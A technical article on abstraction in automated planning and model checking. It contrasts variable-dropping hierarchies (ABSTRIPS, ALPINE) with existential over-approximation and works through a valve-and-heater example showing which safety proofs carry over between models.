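# Over-approximating abstraction and variable-dropping abstraction in planning and verification

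## Abstract models and the two questions asked of them

In automated planning and formal verification, abstraction means replacing a detailed model of a system with a smaller one that a computer can search. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A model checker determines whether a model of a system can ever do something its designers want to rule out. Both are limited by the number of states, which doubles with each added yes-or-no variable. A model with ten such variables has about a thousand states, and one with three hundred has more states than the observable universe has atoms. Grumberg's *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* considers hardware designs with over a million registers.

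Planning and verification both simplify models by leaving out detail. Planners mostly use variable-dropping abstraction, which deletes variables or the conditions that mention them and goes back at least to the 1974 planner ABSTRIPS. Model checkers use over-approximating abstraction, which lets whatever is left out take every value it could have. Every behaviour of the original model therefore has a counterpart in the abstract model, which may also have behaviours the original lacks.

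The choice matters when someone wants to rely on a proof. A proof that a plan is safe is a proof about a model, and any model omits nearly all of the world. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, gave the classic example. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland signalled a large Soviet missile attack because its radar was picking up echoes from the moon, which had risen. Nobody launched a counter-attack, partly because those assessing the threat found a massive attack implausible while Khrushchev was in New York. Smith argued that a correctness proof would not have caught the problem. Such a proof shows only that a program agrees with its specification, and engineers base both on the same model, so if the model omits the moon, the specification does too. Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

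That may understate what proofs can establish about the code they cover. A blog post of April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes an attack on a compression library that AI agents had written and verified in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Over 105 million runs on machine-generated inputs found no memory error in the verified code. They did find two bugs, one in an unverified archive parser and the other in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean proof assumes is correct.

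Guaranteed safe AI, a family of research programmes in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), would base safety proofs on formal models of an AI system's surroundings. Writing such a model by hand for every new situation is impractical, so Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, tested whether language models could do it. They write that "a correct planner cannot compensate" for a model of the wrong problem. For nine simple games, they compared the language models' work with their own reference models. Five language models wrote 135 game models, of which 134 passed a mechanical audit of whether they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. Most of the errors on games were additions. Claude Opus 5, for instance, added bids that one game's description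 had ruled out. On open-ended situations, four of the five language models instead omitted structure that the researchers expected. The matching score also penalises legitimate choices of finer or coarser detail, so some of the 106 game models that passed the audit but did not match the reference may still be good models.

An abstract model leaves out details of the world in two stages. Somebody first writes a detailed model, called the concrete model, which already omits most of the world. A person or program then makes a smaller abstract model from it. Mathematics can settle whether a safety proof carries over between the two models, because both are mathematical objects. Despite its name, the concrete model can't be proved to match the world in the same way, because the world is not a mathematical object.

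### States, actions and runs

A *state variable* is a quantity that takes one of finitely many values, such as a valve that is open or closed. A *state* gives every variable one value. An *action* has a *precondition*, which lists the values that must hold before an agent can take it, and an *effect*, which lists the values that hold afterwards. Bäckström and Jonsson (2012), in *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning*, treat the effect as an overwriting. Write s[x] for the value of variable x in state s. If the agent takes an action with effect e in state s, the next state t has

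- t[x] = e[x] for every variable x that e mentions;
- t[x] = s[x] for every other variable.

The second line is *inertia*, the assumption that whatever no action changes stays the same. This limits how the modelled system can behave. For example, a valve cannot drift shut between two steps unless the modeller has written an action that shuts it.

A *conditional effect* takes place only if some condition holds when the agent acts. If that condition fails, the action still goes ahead without the effect, whereas a failed precondition makes the action unavailable, so the model has no step for it. For example, an agent that presses the switch of a lamp with no bulb carries on with its plan and may not know that the room is still dark. Bäckström and Jonsson's formalism has no conditional effects, though richer planning languages do.

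A *run* is a sequence of states that begins in an initial state and moves from each state to the next by a step of the model. A state is *reachable* if some run contains it. A model may have several initial states, when the modeller does not know the exact starting state, and an action may have several possible outcomes. If the model assigns no probabilities to these possibilities, it is *nondeterministic*.

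An *abstraction function* α maps each concrete state to an abstract state. The *concretization* of an abstract state a is the set of all concrete states that α maps to a, γ(a) = {s : α(s) = a}. One of Grumberg's examples is a program with a single integer variable and an α that keeps only the variable's sign. This gives three abstract states, and the concretization of "positive" is the set {1, 2, 3, …}. Dropping a variable also defines an abstraction function, which maps two concrete states to the same abstract state if they differ at most in the dropped variable.

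Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) connected this machinery with abstract interpretation, Cousot and Cousot's general theory of approximating programs, in which a *Galois connection* links the concrete and abstract levels. For a set X of concrete states, α(X) is the set of abstract states that represent them. For a set A of abstract states, γ(A) is the set of concrete states they represent. The connection requires that α(X) ⊆ A exactly when X ⊆ γ(A).

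### Reaching a goal and avoiding a bad state

A user can ask two questions about a model. The goal question is whether some run reaches a goal state. The safety question is whether every run avoids the bad states, and a claim that every run does is called a *safety property*. An example is the claim that an elevator never moves with its doors open. The claim that the elevator eventually stops for every caller is not a safety property, because no finite wait can refute it.

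Planners are traditionally used for the goal question and model checkers for the safety question, but a single search can serve both. In *Taming Numbers and Durations in the Model Checking Integrated Planning System*, Edelkamp (2003) points out that one can cast a planning goal as an error and read the trail to the error as a plan. If you give a planner the goal "doors open and elevator moving", any plan it finds shows that the elevator is unsafe. For the same set of states, a yes to the safety question is therefore a no to the goal question. A planner's user acts on a run that the search has found, whereas someone relying on a safety proof acts on the absence of any such run, which a search can establish only by covering every reachable state.

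This is why the same mistake in a model causes opposite errors in the two answers. An example is a graph with four states: a start S, a middle state M, a goal G and a bad state B. In the concrete model the only steps are S→M and M→B, so the agent can never reach G and can end up in B. The next examples alter this graph in two ways.

| Model | Steps | Does some run reach G? | Does every run avoid B? |
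|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | S→M, M→B | No | No |
| One step too many | S→M, M→B, M→G | Yes (false) | No |
| One step too few | S→M | No | Yes (false) |

The extra step M→G produces a plan that does not work, because the only real step from M leads to B. It does not change the safety answer to a false yes, because adding steps never removes a run, and a search can still find the run into B. Deleting M→B instead makes the proof of safety worthless, but any plan that remains in the smaller graph is a real one.

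A "no" answer can also be wrong. If the concrete steps were S→M and M→G, adding a step M→B would raise a false alarm about a safe system, and deleting M→G would hide a working plan. Such errors waste time, possibly a lot of it, but they don't harm anyone who relies only on "yes" answers.

An abstract model is an *over-approximation* if every concrete run has an abstract counterpart, though the model may have extra runs. It is an *under-approximation* if every abstract run has a concrete counterpart, though some concrete runs may be missing. Safety carries over from an over-approximation to the concrete model. Suppose that for every concrete run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ the sequence α(s₀), α(s₁), …, α(sₙ) is an abstract run. Then if some concrete run ended in a bad state sₙ, an abstract run would end in α(sₙ). So if no abstract run reaches an abstract state that represents a bad concrete state, no concrete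 run reaches a bad state. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, which describes a method for improving abstract models step by step, relies on this inference. An abstract run that reaches such a state does not prove that the concrete model is unsafe because, as Charlton and Huth warn, bad behaviour in an over-approximating model may be an artefact of the approximation.

One abstract state may represent both good and bad concrete states, so it must be labelled with care. For a safety proof, the modeller has to label an abstract state as bad if any state in its concretization is bad. Goals need the stricter rule. Bonet, Francès and Geffner (2018), in *Learning Features and Abstract Actions for Computing Generalized Plans*, require every concrete state that fits the abstract description of the goal to be a goal state. A modeller who uses the same rule for both will get one of the two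 questions wrong, even if all the steps are right.

Some planning research also asks about every run. In *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso look for plans that are certain to achieve the goal whichever nondeterministic outcomes occur. These plans may contain conditionals and loops. An outcome missing from the model can invalidate such a plan, just as it can invalidate a safety proof. Which errors are tolerable therefore depends on the question being asked, in planning and verification alike.

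### Two meanings of "sound"

Planning and verification researchers both call a good abstraction "sound", but they mean opposite things by it. For Bäckström and Jonsson, an abstraction is sound, roughly, if every abstract path corresponds to some path in the original graph, and complete if every original path has an abstract counterpart. Soundness in this sense keeps a planner from wasting effort on abstract plans that cannot be *refined*, meaning that the actions they leave out cannot be filled in. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) likewise uses a "sound abstraction" to obtain low-level plans from high-level ones. In model checking, an abstraction is sound if properties of the abstract model also hold of the concrete one. For safety properties, this requires the condition that Bäckström and Jonsson call completeness.

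An example from Bonet and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. In Blocksworld, a standard test problem in which a gripper stacks and unstacks blocks, they use only two features, whether the gripper holds a block and how many blocks lie above a particular block x. Their abstract model has two actions, one that picks up a block from above x and one that puts the held block down elsewhere. This set of actions is sound in the planning sense, since whenever an abstract action is available, some concrete action does the same thing, and it yields a correct general plan for clearing x. They note that it is not complete, because no abstract action corresponds to stacking a block above x. The same model therefore gives the wrong answer to the safety question of whether x, if it starts clear, can ever be covered. No abstract run covers x, but in Blocksworld the gripper can take a block from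 another tower and put it there. Bonet and colleagues did not build the abstraction to answer that question, but a reader who saw it described as "sound" might well use it that way.

The same split exists within verification. Ball, Kupferman and Yorsh (2005), in *Abstraction for Falsification*, observe that much practical work with formal methods aims to find errors rather than prove their absence. For that work, an abstraction is sound if errors in the abstract system also exist in the concrete one, and they stress that such an abstraction may not be sound for verification. Their framework uses several kinds of abstract step. A "may" step from abstract state a to a′ over-approximates, because it exists whenever at least one concrete state represented by a can step to one represented by a′. The usual kind of "must" step under-approximates, because it requires that every concrete state represented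 by a can do so.

Their example is the assignment x := x − 3, with abstract states that record only whether x is greater than 6. The state "greater than 6" has a may step to itself, because 10 goes to 7, but no must step to itself, because 7, 8 and 9 go to 4, 5 and 6. A proof that x can never drop to 6 or below has to account for those three cases, which a model with only must steps might leave out.

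The phrase *sound for safety* removes the ambiguity. An abstraction is sound for safety if it over-approximates.

### A tank with a valve and a heater

A small system is enough to show the difference at work. A tank has three binary variables:

- q, the power to the valve's actuator (1 is on);
- v, the valve (1 is open);
- h, the heater (1 is on).

There are two actions, open_valve and start_heater. Open_valve has a conditional effect, which sets v to 1 if q is 1 and otherwise does nothing. Start_heater sets h to 1 whatever the other variables are. A state is bad if the heater is on (h = 1) while the valve is closed (v = 0). At the start, v and h are both 0. The power (q) may be on or off, and it stays that way by inertia because neither action changes it.

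Plan A is open_valve, then start_heater. Plan B is open_valve, then start_heater only if v is 1. With each state written as (q, v, h), the concrete model has these runs:

| Plan | Power | Run | Reaches a bad state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | q = 1 | (1,0,0) → (1,1,0) → (1,1,1) | No |
| A | q = 0 | (0,0,0) → (0,0,0) → (0,0,1) | Yes |
| B | q = 1 | (1,0,0) → (1,1,0) → (1,1,1) | No |
| B | q = 0 | (0,0,0) → (0,0,0), heater stays off | No |

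Suppose the goal is to have the heater on with the valve open. Plans A and B each have a run that reaches it, so the goal question does not distinguish them, but the safety question does. Plan A is unsafe because it has a run into (0,0,1), even though it works perfectly whenever the power is on. Plan B is safe for either value of q, but it does nothing useful when the power is off, so it is not a strong plan in the sense of Cimatti and colleagues. No strong plan exists here, because neither action opens the valve without power.

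The conditional effect makes plan A dangerous. If q = 1 were a precondition of open_valve, the plan would stop at its first step when the power is off, and the heater would never start. Instead, open_valve leaves the state unchanged when the power is off, and plan A continues to the next action. Plan B checks v, one of the two variables that define a bad state, before it acts, so it does not need to check q.

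The variable q does not appear in the definition of a bad state or in the goal either. A modeller who wanted to shrink this model from three variables to two would probably delete q.

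## How planners drop detail: ABSTRIPS and ALPINE

ABSTRIPS, the planner Earl Sacerdoti built in 1974, would probably have kept q, because it first leaves out conditions the agent can change. Suppose open_valve has the precondition q = 1, meaning the power is on. If the power is off, no plan can restore it, so the planner should find that out early. But the planner can ignore a closed door while working out a robot's route, because the robot can open the door on the way.

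ABSTRIPS extends STRIPS, an earlier planner for a robot that moves between rooms, pushes boxes, and opens and closes doors. ABSTRIPS works through a series of models called an *abstraction hierarchy*. The top model includes the fewest conditions, each lower model restores more, and the bottom one is the concrete model.

### Criticality values

ABSTRIPS gives every precondition of every action a number called its *criticality*. At each level, it ignores the preconditions whose criticality is below that level's threshold. Sacerdoti explained only vaguely how the system assigns these numbers, so Knoblock reconstructed the method in *An Analysis of ABSTRIPS* (1992). According to his *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (1994), a person first supplies a rough ranking of the kinds of condition in the domain. ABSTRIPS gives the highest criticality to conditions that no action can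 change. For each remaining precondition, it assumes that everything ranked higher already holds and looks for a short plan to achieve the precondition. If it finds none, it gives the precondition the next-highest value. Otherwise, it treats the precondition as a detail and sets its value according to the person's ranking.

In the robot domain this gives four levels. Say that the robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, the door between the rooms is closed, and the goal is to have the box in room 1. Slightly simplified, the plan grows like this:

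| Conditions checked | Plan at this level |
|---|---|
| Which rooms a door connects; whether the box can be pushed | Push box through door |
| Also which room everything is in | Go through door; push box through door |
| Also whether doors are open | Open door; go through door; push box through door |
| Also what is next to what | Go to door; open door; go through door; go to box; push box to door; push box through door |

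The planner builds each plan from the more abstract one before it. It treats the states that the abstract plan passes through as intermediate goals and looks for the extra actions needed to reach each one. When it starts checking doors, for example, it finds that "go through door" needs an open door and inserts one action, so it never has to search for all six actions at once.

Sometimes the planner cannot fill a gap. In a version of the domain with locks and keys, the abstract plan may lead through a locked door whose key is out of reach. The planner then has to *backtrack*, returning to a higher level to look for a different abstract plan. If this happens often, the planner may do more work than it would without abstraction.

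### Relaxed and reduced models

ABSTRIPS deletes only preconditions. Its abstract states and goals still include every variable, and its actions keep all their effects. The result is a *relaxed model*, which has the same states as the concrete model but extra steps between them. ALPINE, which Knoblock wrote to generate hierarchies for the general-purpose planner PRODIGY, builds *reduced models* instead. A reduced model drops the chosen facts from states, goals, preconditions and effects, so it has fewer states than the concrete model.

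In one of Knoblock's test problems, the goal is to have box a in room 1, box b in room 6, the robot in room 3 and two doors closed, one of them the door to room 1. With the hierarchy from ABSTRIPS, the planner plans for all five goals at a level that ignores the preconditions about doors. It moves box a into room 1, closes the door, and then moves the robot out through the closed door. At the next level, it has to reopen the door, which undoes a goal it had already achieved, so it must either backtrack or add steps to close the door again.

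ALPINE's top level for the same problem deals only with the rooms the boxes are in. The level below handles the robot's room and the state of the doors together, so a planner that closes the door from the wrong side notices the conflict immediately. Knoblock ran PRODIGY on this problem in three configurations:

| Configuration | CPU seconds | Nodes searched | Actions in plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstraction | 14.5 | 259 | 25 |
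| ALPINE's hierarchy | 10.2 | 114 | 19 |
| ABSTRIPS's hierarchy | 83.0 | 1,631 | 19 |

The cause, Knoblock found, is that ABSTRIPS implicitly assumes details are independent of one another when it assigns criticality. Considered alone, a closed door is a detail because the robot can open it in a step or two, but it is no longer a detail when the goal requires the door to be closed. On 200 randomly generated problems in the robot domain, PRODIGY was significantly slower with ABSTRIPS's hierarchy than with no abstraction, though the plans were shorter. Knoblock concedes that the comparison isn't completely fair, because Sacerdoti designed the hierarchy for STRIPS, whose best-first search would probably lose less time on a bad abstract plan than PRODIGY's depth-first search.

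### How ALPINE chooses its levels

Knoblock wanted hierarchies in which filling in the details never disturbs what the abstract plan has achieved. To find them, ALPINE works out which facts an agent might have to change while changing others. It starts from the goal and considers each action that could achieve part of it. It draws an arrow from the effect that achieves that part to each of the action's other effects and, with some exceptions, to each precondition. It then treats those preconditions as goals and repeats the process. An arrow from x to y means that x must not be at a lower level than y. If arrows lead from x to y and back again, x and y must share a level, so ALPINE merges all the facts on a common loop. It then sorts the merged groups into a single order consistent with the remaining arrows.

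The Tower of Hanoi is the clearest example. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, which the player moves one at a time without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving the large disk from peg 1 to peg 3 has two effects, since the disk leaves one peg and arrives at the other. These paired effects link the three positions of each disk in a loop. The move also requires both smaller disks to be off those two pegs, so arrows run from the large disk's positions to those of the smaller disks. No arrows run back, because the small disk can move regardless of where the large one is. With three disks, ALPINE therefore produces three levels, one per disk, ordered by size. The top-level plan moves the large disk once. The next level adds two moves of the medium disk, and the last adds four moves of the small one, for a full solution of seven moves.

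In the robot problem, closing a door may require the robot to be in a certain room, and getting there may require opening a door. Because of this circular dependency, ALPINE puts doors and the robot's position on the same level. For a problem that only involves moving boxes, doors are details and can go at the bottom of the hierarchy. ABSTRIPS uses the same hierarchy for both problems.

ALPINE conservatively draws arrows for interactions that could happen, whether or not they do in the problem at hand. With enough arrows, the whole graph becomes one loop, leaving no abstraction. This happens in Blocksworld, even though there is a sensible order for building a tower that puts the conditions on the bottom block at the top level. The result also depends on how the model is written. If a single general action moves any disk in the Tower of Hanoi, the basic version of ALPINE finds no levels, and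 Knoblock had to extend the program to recover them.

### What an abstract plan promises

Much of the theory from this period concerns the relation between plans at different levels. Josh Tenenberg identified the *upward solution property*, which means that if the concrete problem has a solution, a chain of abstract plans leads down to it, each refining the one above. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, credit him with showing that ABSTRIPS-style hierarchies always have this property. They have it because a working concrete plan still works after some facts are deleted from the model. Every remaining precondition is still satisfied, and the plan still reaches whatever remains of the goal. The planner can remove any actions that no longer serve a purpose.

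It follows that if the abstract problem has no solution, neither does the concrete one, so a planner can stop searching. But the argument assumes actions without conditional effects. The tank has a conditional effect, so we can't rely on this argument to prove it safe.

The upward solution property does not guarantee that a particular abstract plan is useful. To address this, Tenenberg defined a *downward solution property*, which holds if the existence of an abstract solution implies that a concrete one exists. Hierarchies that drop conditions can seldom guarantee it, because an abstract action may be available where the concrete action is not. Bacchus and Yang's *downward refinement property* is a little weaker. It requires that if the concrete problem has a solution, every abstract solution can be refined into one. With a hierarchy that has this property, a planner never has to backtrack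 between levels on a solvable problem. Bacchus and Yang give a sufficient test for the property, but they say that hierarchies often lack it in practice.

ALPINE guarantees a property called *ordered monotonicity*. The formal definition came from joint work by Knoblock, Tenenberg and Yang, *Characterizing Abstraction Hierarchies for Planning* (1991). A hierarchy is ordered monotonic if every refinement of an abstract plan leaves the facts established by that plan unchanged. Actions added during refinement may change only facts below the abstract plan's level. Knoblock compares this to designing a house, where an architect who has settled the layout should not have to change it to place the electrical outlets.

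Ordered monotonicity restricts what a refinement can look like but doesn't guarantee that one exists. ALPINE's plan to move a box through a locked door that nobody can unlock is compatible with ordered monotonicity, because the plan has no refinements that could violate it. The same plan violates downward refinement if another route would have worked.

### Savings and losses

The case for hierarchies rests on the cost of long searches. Suppose that at each step a planner can choose among b actions. Finding a plan of length ℓ by brute force takes on the order of b^ℓ steps. Bacchus and Yang model a hierarchy with n levels in which each gap takes k actions to fill. The top level has one gap, the next has k, the one below it k², and so on until the concrete plan has length ℓ = kⁿ. Filling one gap costs about b^k, so the total cost is about

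b^k (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹) = b^k (ℓ − 1)/(k − 1).

For fixed b and k, this grows linearly with ℓ, while b^ℓ grows exponentially. With b = 3, k = 2 and n = 4, the plan has 16 actions. Brute force would take about 43 million steps, and the hierarchy takes 135.

Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, had already proved that search can fall from exponential to linear under stated assumptions. Bacchus and Yang's model shows how much those assumptions matter. If r gaps interact, the planner has to solve them together, which takes about b^(rk) work. If all the gaps interact, nearly all of the saving is lost. Knoblock (1990), in *A Theory of Abstraction for Hierarchical Planning*, acknowledged that such assumptions would be hard to guarantee in general.

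The Tower of Hanoi meets these conditions, and ALPINE's levels reduce the search there from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. But according to *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi*, the benefit depends largely on how much of the original space the planner would have explored without abstraction. Breadth-first search explores all of it and so gains exponentially, but few planners search this way. In *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, Bäckström and Jonsson (1995) add that the shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a search that is linear in the length of the solution is still exponential in the number of disks. They also consider the puzzle too unrealistic to be strong evidence.

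Knoblock's benchmarks on less regular problems are probably better evidence. One hard problem from the robot domain with locks and keys took PRODIGY 194.6 seconds without abstraction and 19.2 seconds with ALPINE's hierarchy, including the time to construct it. The plan also shrank from 76 actions to 45. In a machine-shop domain, where the planner chooses and schedules operations such as drilling and painting, ALPINE's hierarchy cut the time for one problem from 164.7 seconds to 7.0. These were illustrative cases. Over all the solvable problems in each domain, Knoblock found no statistically significant difference in speed, because the overhead of the hierarchy cancelled the gain on easy problems. The difference was significant on the larger problems. On the larger robot problems, PRODIGY did about as well with hand-written search rules as with ALPINE.

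How much abstraction helps also depends on how often abstract plans can be refined. Bacchus and Yang studied this after experiments in which some hierarchies slowed planners down. They assumed that each abstract plan has a probability p of being refinable to the next level. According to Bäckström and Jonsson's summary, the expected search is linear when p is close to 0 or 1, but considerably larger in between, where it can exceed the search needed without abstraction. Bacchus and Yang then built HIGHPOINT, which starts from ALPINE's hierarchy, estimates these probabilities by sampling, and rearranges or merges the levels accordingly. In their tests it outperformed ALPINE.

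Bäckström and Jonsson proved that even a hierarchy with both ordered monotonicity and downward refinement can make planning much worse. A small case of their construction has four switches, A, B, c and d, all initially off. The goal is to have A and B on. The agent can flip c and d at any time, but it can flip A only while c and d are both on, and B only while both are off. The shortest plan turns on B, then c, d and A.

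If the hierarchy puts B above A, the planner finds this plan by first choosing to turn on B, then adding A after it, and finally inserting c and d before A. If A is above B, the planner chooses to turn on A first and B second. It must then turn c and d on for A and off again for B, which takes six actions instead of four. In larger versions, another pair of switches controls c and d in the same way, a further pair controls that one, and so on. Each additional pair must be switched twice as often as the pair above it. With n switches, the good hierarchy gives a plan of n actions, and the bad one gives a plan of 2^(n/2+1) − 2. For 40 switches, the plans have 40 and 2,097,150 actions.

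ALPINE draws no arrow between A and B, so it may put either on top. HIGHPOINT cannot distinguish the two orders either, because every abstract plan is refinable in both. One of ALPINE's heuristics would merge the levels below A and B, and Knoblock told Bäckström and Jonsson that this was the right behaviour in such a case. They reply that the exponential gap returns if the goal includes every switch. They also prove that it is NP-hard to choose, from the orders ALPINE allows, one that still lets a planner find a shortest plan, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. A planner with no hierarchy solves their example quickly if it favours reusing actions already in its plan. Bäckström and Jonsson conclude that finding a good hierarchy still depends on domain-specific heuristics, not that planners should give up abstraction.

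The plan with two million actions is still correct, because the planner restores every precondition at the bottom of the hierarchy. A poor choice of levels slows the search and may produce an absurdly long plan, but it cannot make the planner return a plan that fails in the concrete model. Dropping detail becomes dangerous when the abstract model is the last one checked. In Knoblock's test problem, the plan in which the robot closes a door and then goes through it was complete and correct at the level that ignored whether doors were open. The mistake appeared only at the next level. A safety proof that ends with the abstract model would miss this kind of mistake because it never checks a more detailed level.

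## How model checkers drop detail: existential abstraction

A model checker often searches only the abstract model, because the concrete model is too large to search. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) shows how to build an abstract model such that, if no run of it reaches a bad state, no run of the concrete model does either.

### The definition

Each state of the concrete model has *labels*, which are the basic facts true in it, such as "the valve is open". For an abstraction function α, the *existential abstraction* of the model follows three rules:

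- An abstract state a is initial if some concrete state s with α(s) = a is initial.
- There is a step from a to b if some concrete state s with α(s) = a has a step to some concrete state t with α(t) = b.
- A fact labels a if it labels some concrete state s with α(s) = a.

The method is called existential because its rules use the word "some", and logicians call a claim that something exists an existential claim. Ball, Kupferman and Yorsh call its steps "may" steps. The first two rules come from the 1994 paper, and the third comes from *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues. If a modeller adds initial states and steps, a safety proof on the model is still sound, but each addition makes the model less accurate. Existential abstraction is the most accurate choice for a given α.

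Much of this comes from abstract interpretation. In 1994 Clarke and colleagues described their way of running a program on abstract values as exactly the Cousots' idea, put to a different use. Abstract interpretation was mostly used in compilers to work out what can be true at a given point in a program, and compilers trade precision for speed because programs are long. Model checking also requires the steps between states, with enough precision to prove the property. Compiler writers could design an abstraction once, by hand, but someone verifying a circuit may want a new one for every property, so the tool has to work out the abstract steps itself.

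### Why a proof carries over

Existential abstraction always over-approximates because every concrete run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ maps to an abstract run α(s₀), α(s₁), …, α(sₙ). This follows by induction on the number of steps.

- A run with no steps is a single initial state s₀. By the first rule, α(s₀) is initial, so it is an abstract run.
- Suppose the claim holds for runs of n steps, and take a concrete run of n + 1 steps. Its first n steps have an abstract counterpart ending in α(sₙ). The last step goes from sₙ to sₙ₊₁. These two states are the "some s" and "some t" that the second rule requires, so the abstract model has a step from α(sₙ) to α(sₙ₊₁), and the abstract run continues.

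An abstract bad state that no abstract run reaches therefore has no reachable concrete member.

In *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, Grumberg states the same result using a *simulation relation*, which pairs concrete states with abstract states so that every concrete step has a matching abstract step. Here, the relation pairs each s with α(s).

The induction works for any α, so the abstract steps cover every concrete run however you group the states. A bad grouping causes false alarms. At the extreme, if α maps every state to a single abstract state, that state is both initial and bad, so you can't prove anything with the model.

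### Which properties carry over

The labels place a condition on α. Suppose we drop v from the tank model instead of q, and want to prove that the valve is open whenever the heater is on. The abstract state "power on, heater on" stands for two concrete states, one with the valve open and one with it closed. Under the third rule, it gets the label "valve open" because one of those states has that label. The abstract state "power off, heater on" gets the label for the same reason. A model checker using these labels would pass plan A, even though plan A starts the heater with the valve closed if there is no power.

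The 2003 paper by Clarke and colleagues rules this out by requiring α to be *appropriate* for the property, meaning it never merges two states if a basic fact used in the property is true in one and false in the other. The 1994 paper rules it out by allowing only abstract values in properties. The stricter labelling rule for bad states would also reject plan A, but with v dropped it labels every heater-on state bad, so it would reject every other plan that starts the heater too.

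The property must also be about all runs. The 1994 theorem covers every property expressible in ACTL*, a logic whose formulas can state what happens on all runs from a state but cannot state that some run exists. Its formulas may negate only basic facts, since "not every run avoids the goal" would mean that some run reaches it. The theorem covers more than safety properties. One of Grumberg's examples is the claim that the system eventually grants every request.

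If such a claim holds in the abstract model, it holds in the concrete one, but a claim that is true of the concrete model can fail in the abstract one. Consider an American traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, and an α that merges green and yellow into "go". Because green has a step to yellow, "go" has a step to itself. The abstract light can therefore stay on "go" forever, so the claim that the light always returns to red fails in the abstract model even though it is true of the concrete one. This kind of loop causes fewer problems for safety properties, because repeating it reaches no new state.

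### The tank with its power hidden

The tank model has three binary variables, so it has eight states. The function α maps each state (q, v, h) to (v, h), which leaves four abstract states. This α is appropriate because q does not appear in the definition of a bad state. The only initial abstract state is (0,0), with the valve closed and the heater off, and the only bad one is (0,1).

| Abstract state (v, h) | After open_valve | After start_heater |
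|---|---|---|
| (0,0) valve closed, heater off | (0,0) or (1,0) | (0,1) |
| (1,0) valve open, heater off | (1,0) | (1,1) |
| (0,1) valve closed, heater on: bad | (0,1) or (1,1) | (0,1) |
| (1,1) valve open, heater on | (1,1) | (1,1) |

Only open_valve, the action that depends on q, has changed. It has a single outcome in each state of the concrete model, but in the abstract model it may or may not open a closed valve, because only one of the two concrete states that (0,0) represents has power.

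Under plan A, the tank may be in (0,0) or (1,0) after open_valve, and in (0,1) or (1,1) after start_heater. The run (0,0) → (0,0) → (0,1) ends in the bad state, so the model checker returns it as a counterexample. This counterexample is real because it matches the concrete run with the power off, but a model checker has to check that separately.

Under plan B, the tank is again in (0,0) or (1,0) after open_valve. From (0,0), where v is 0, the plan does nothing more, and from (1,0) it takes the tank to (1,1). No run reaches (0,1), so plan B is safe. The proof does not use q, so one can rely on it without knowing whether the power is on.

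The proof covers slightly more behavior than the concrete model allows. In the concrete model, the power stays on or stays off. The abstract model omits q, so each use of open_valve may succeed or fail regardless of what happened before. If an agent tried open_valve twice, the abstract model would contain a run, absent from the concrete model, in which the first attempt fails and the second succeeds. Such extra runs could be a problem for plan A's successors, but they make the proof for plan B slightly stronger, because it shows that the plan is also safe when the power supply cuts in and out.

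The abstract model is less reliable for the goal question. Suppose the power is off at the start, so (0,0,0) is the only initial state. Then no concrete run opens the valve. The second rule still covers every concrete state, reachable or not, so the abstract model keeps all the steps in the table. It therefore has a run from (0,0) to (1,0) to (1,1), where the heater is on and the valve is open, but a plan based on that run cannot work.

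Clarke and two colleagues warned in 1994 that a property asserting the existence of a run may hold in the abstraction but not in the original system, because abstraction adds behaviour. To show that a system never gets stuck, for instance, the user has to prove the stronger property that it always makes progress. In a footnote, one of the three calls this the right thing to prove anyway, preferring systems that "will do something useful to those that might". That is reasonable advice for circuits, but it doesn't help in determining whether any plan exists, which requires an abstraction with stricter steps.

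### Computing the abstract steps

Finding the steps of an existential abstraction directly requires some representation of all the concrete steps, and if those were easy to handle, there would be less need for an abstraction. Clarke, Grumberg and Long therefore work from the text of the program or circuit description, which is much smaller than the set of states it describes. They translate the text into a logical formula and abstract each of its basic operations separately.

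This loses some accuracy. The 2003 paper gives an example with a traffic light and a car. The car may drive in the next moment only if the light is green now, and the light can turn red only from yellow. So the car never drives on red, because the light would have to be both green and yellow just before.

If the program now merges green and yellow into a single value and abstracts the whole system at once, the property still holds, because no single concrete state allows both the light to turn red and the car to drive. If it instead abstracts the light and the car separately, the light can turn red from the merged value because yellow allows it, and the car can drive because green allows it. The combined model can then reach "red and driving", so the model checker raises a false alarm. Any proof that succeeds in this coarser model is still valid, because the model has all the steps of the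 existential abstraction and some more.

In their 1994 paper, Clarke and his co-authors used this method to verify programs that were out of reach without abstraction, including a multiplier for 16-bit numbers. The remainder of a product after division by m depends only on the remainders of the two factors, so α can replace a number by its remainder. One factor had to stay concrete because the multiplier reads it bit by bit to decide when to add. They checked every pair of remainders for m = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. No two of these numbers share a factor greater than 1, and their product is 110,880, more than the 65,536 values a 16-bit number can take, so the five remainders determine the result. The whole check took just under half an hour of computing time, while checking the same formulas on the unabstracted multiplier proved impractical.

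That specification accepted either a correct product or an overflow signal, so a multiplier that always signalled overflow would have passed. The researchers closed this gap with a second abstraction, which kept only the number of binary digits in each value. They used it to show that the multiplier doesn't signal overflow when the lengths of the factors add up to 16 or less, and does when they add up to 18 or more. (At 17 it depends on the numbers.) Neither abstraction could be used to check the other's property. The second check took less than a minute.

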